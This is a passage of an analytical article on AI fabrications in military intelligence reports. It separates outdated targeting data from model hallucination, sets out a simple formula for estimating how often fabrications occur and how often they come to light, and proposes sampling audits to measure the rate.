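According to these accounts, the targeting data for the school was out of date, and the warning either did not reach or did not persuade the people who needed it. No model invented anything about the school. The senators group the two causes together when they write of spurious outputs "based on outdated input data or outright hallucination", but each needs a different remedy. A citation check would pass an old database entry, because the entry exists and matches the target list. To catch the error, somebody has to check the entry's date and ask for a newer picture.

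### What leaked cases say about frequency

A single well-publicised case can make fabrication in intelligence reports seem common, and the lack of others can make it seem rare. Neither impression is sound. Let *N* be the number of reports that analysts write with AI, *f* the share that contain a fabrication, and *s* the share of those fabrications that become public. The expected number of known cases *K* is

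$$K = N f s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f = \frac{K}{N s}$$

Suppose analysts had written 100,000 such reports and one fabrication had become public. If every fabrication comes to light, *f* is 0.001 percent. If only one in a thousand does, about 1,000 reports contain invented content and *f* is 1 percent. The public knows neither *N* nor *s*. The number of prompts on GenAI.mil cannot be used as *N*, because a prompt may ask for a leave request or a line of code.

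The value of *s* also differs greatly between kinds of error. The ship incident became news because the false claim set aircraft in motion, officials discovered the error, and people who knew about it talked to reporters. A fabricated detail in a background paper may never meet any of those conditions. Errors that hide a real threat are especially hard to notice. If the chatbot had called a real shipment of nuclear components harmless, no boarding party would have assembled and nobody would have had a reason to reopen the report.

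Even a reliable count of AI fabrications would need a baseline, because analysts also wrote false reports before they had chatbots. Inspectors general could draw random samples of reports written with and without AI and trace every factual claim to its source. The samples would have to be large, because if 1 percent of reports contained a fabrication, a sample of 300 would still have about a 5 percent chance of including none of them (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the auditors also recorded the model and reasoning setting used for each report, they could compare reasoning with direct answers, but they would have to allow for differences in the tasks that analysts gave to each.
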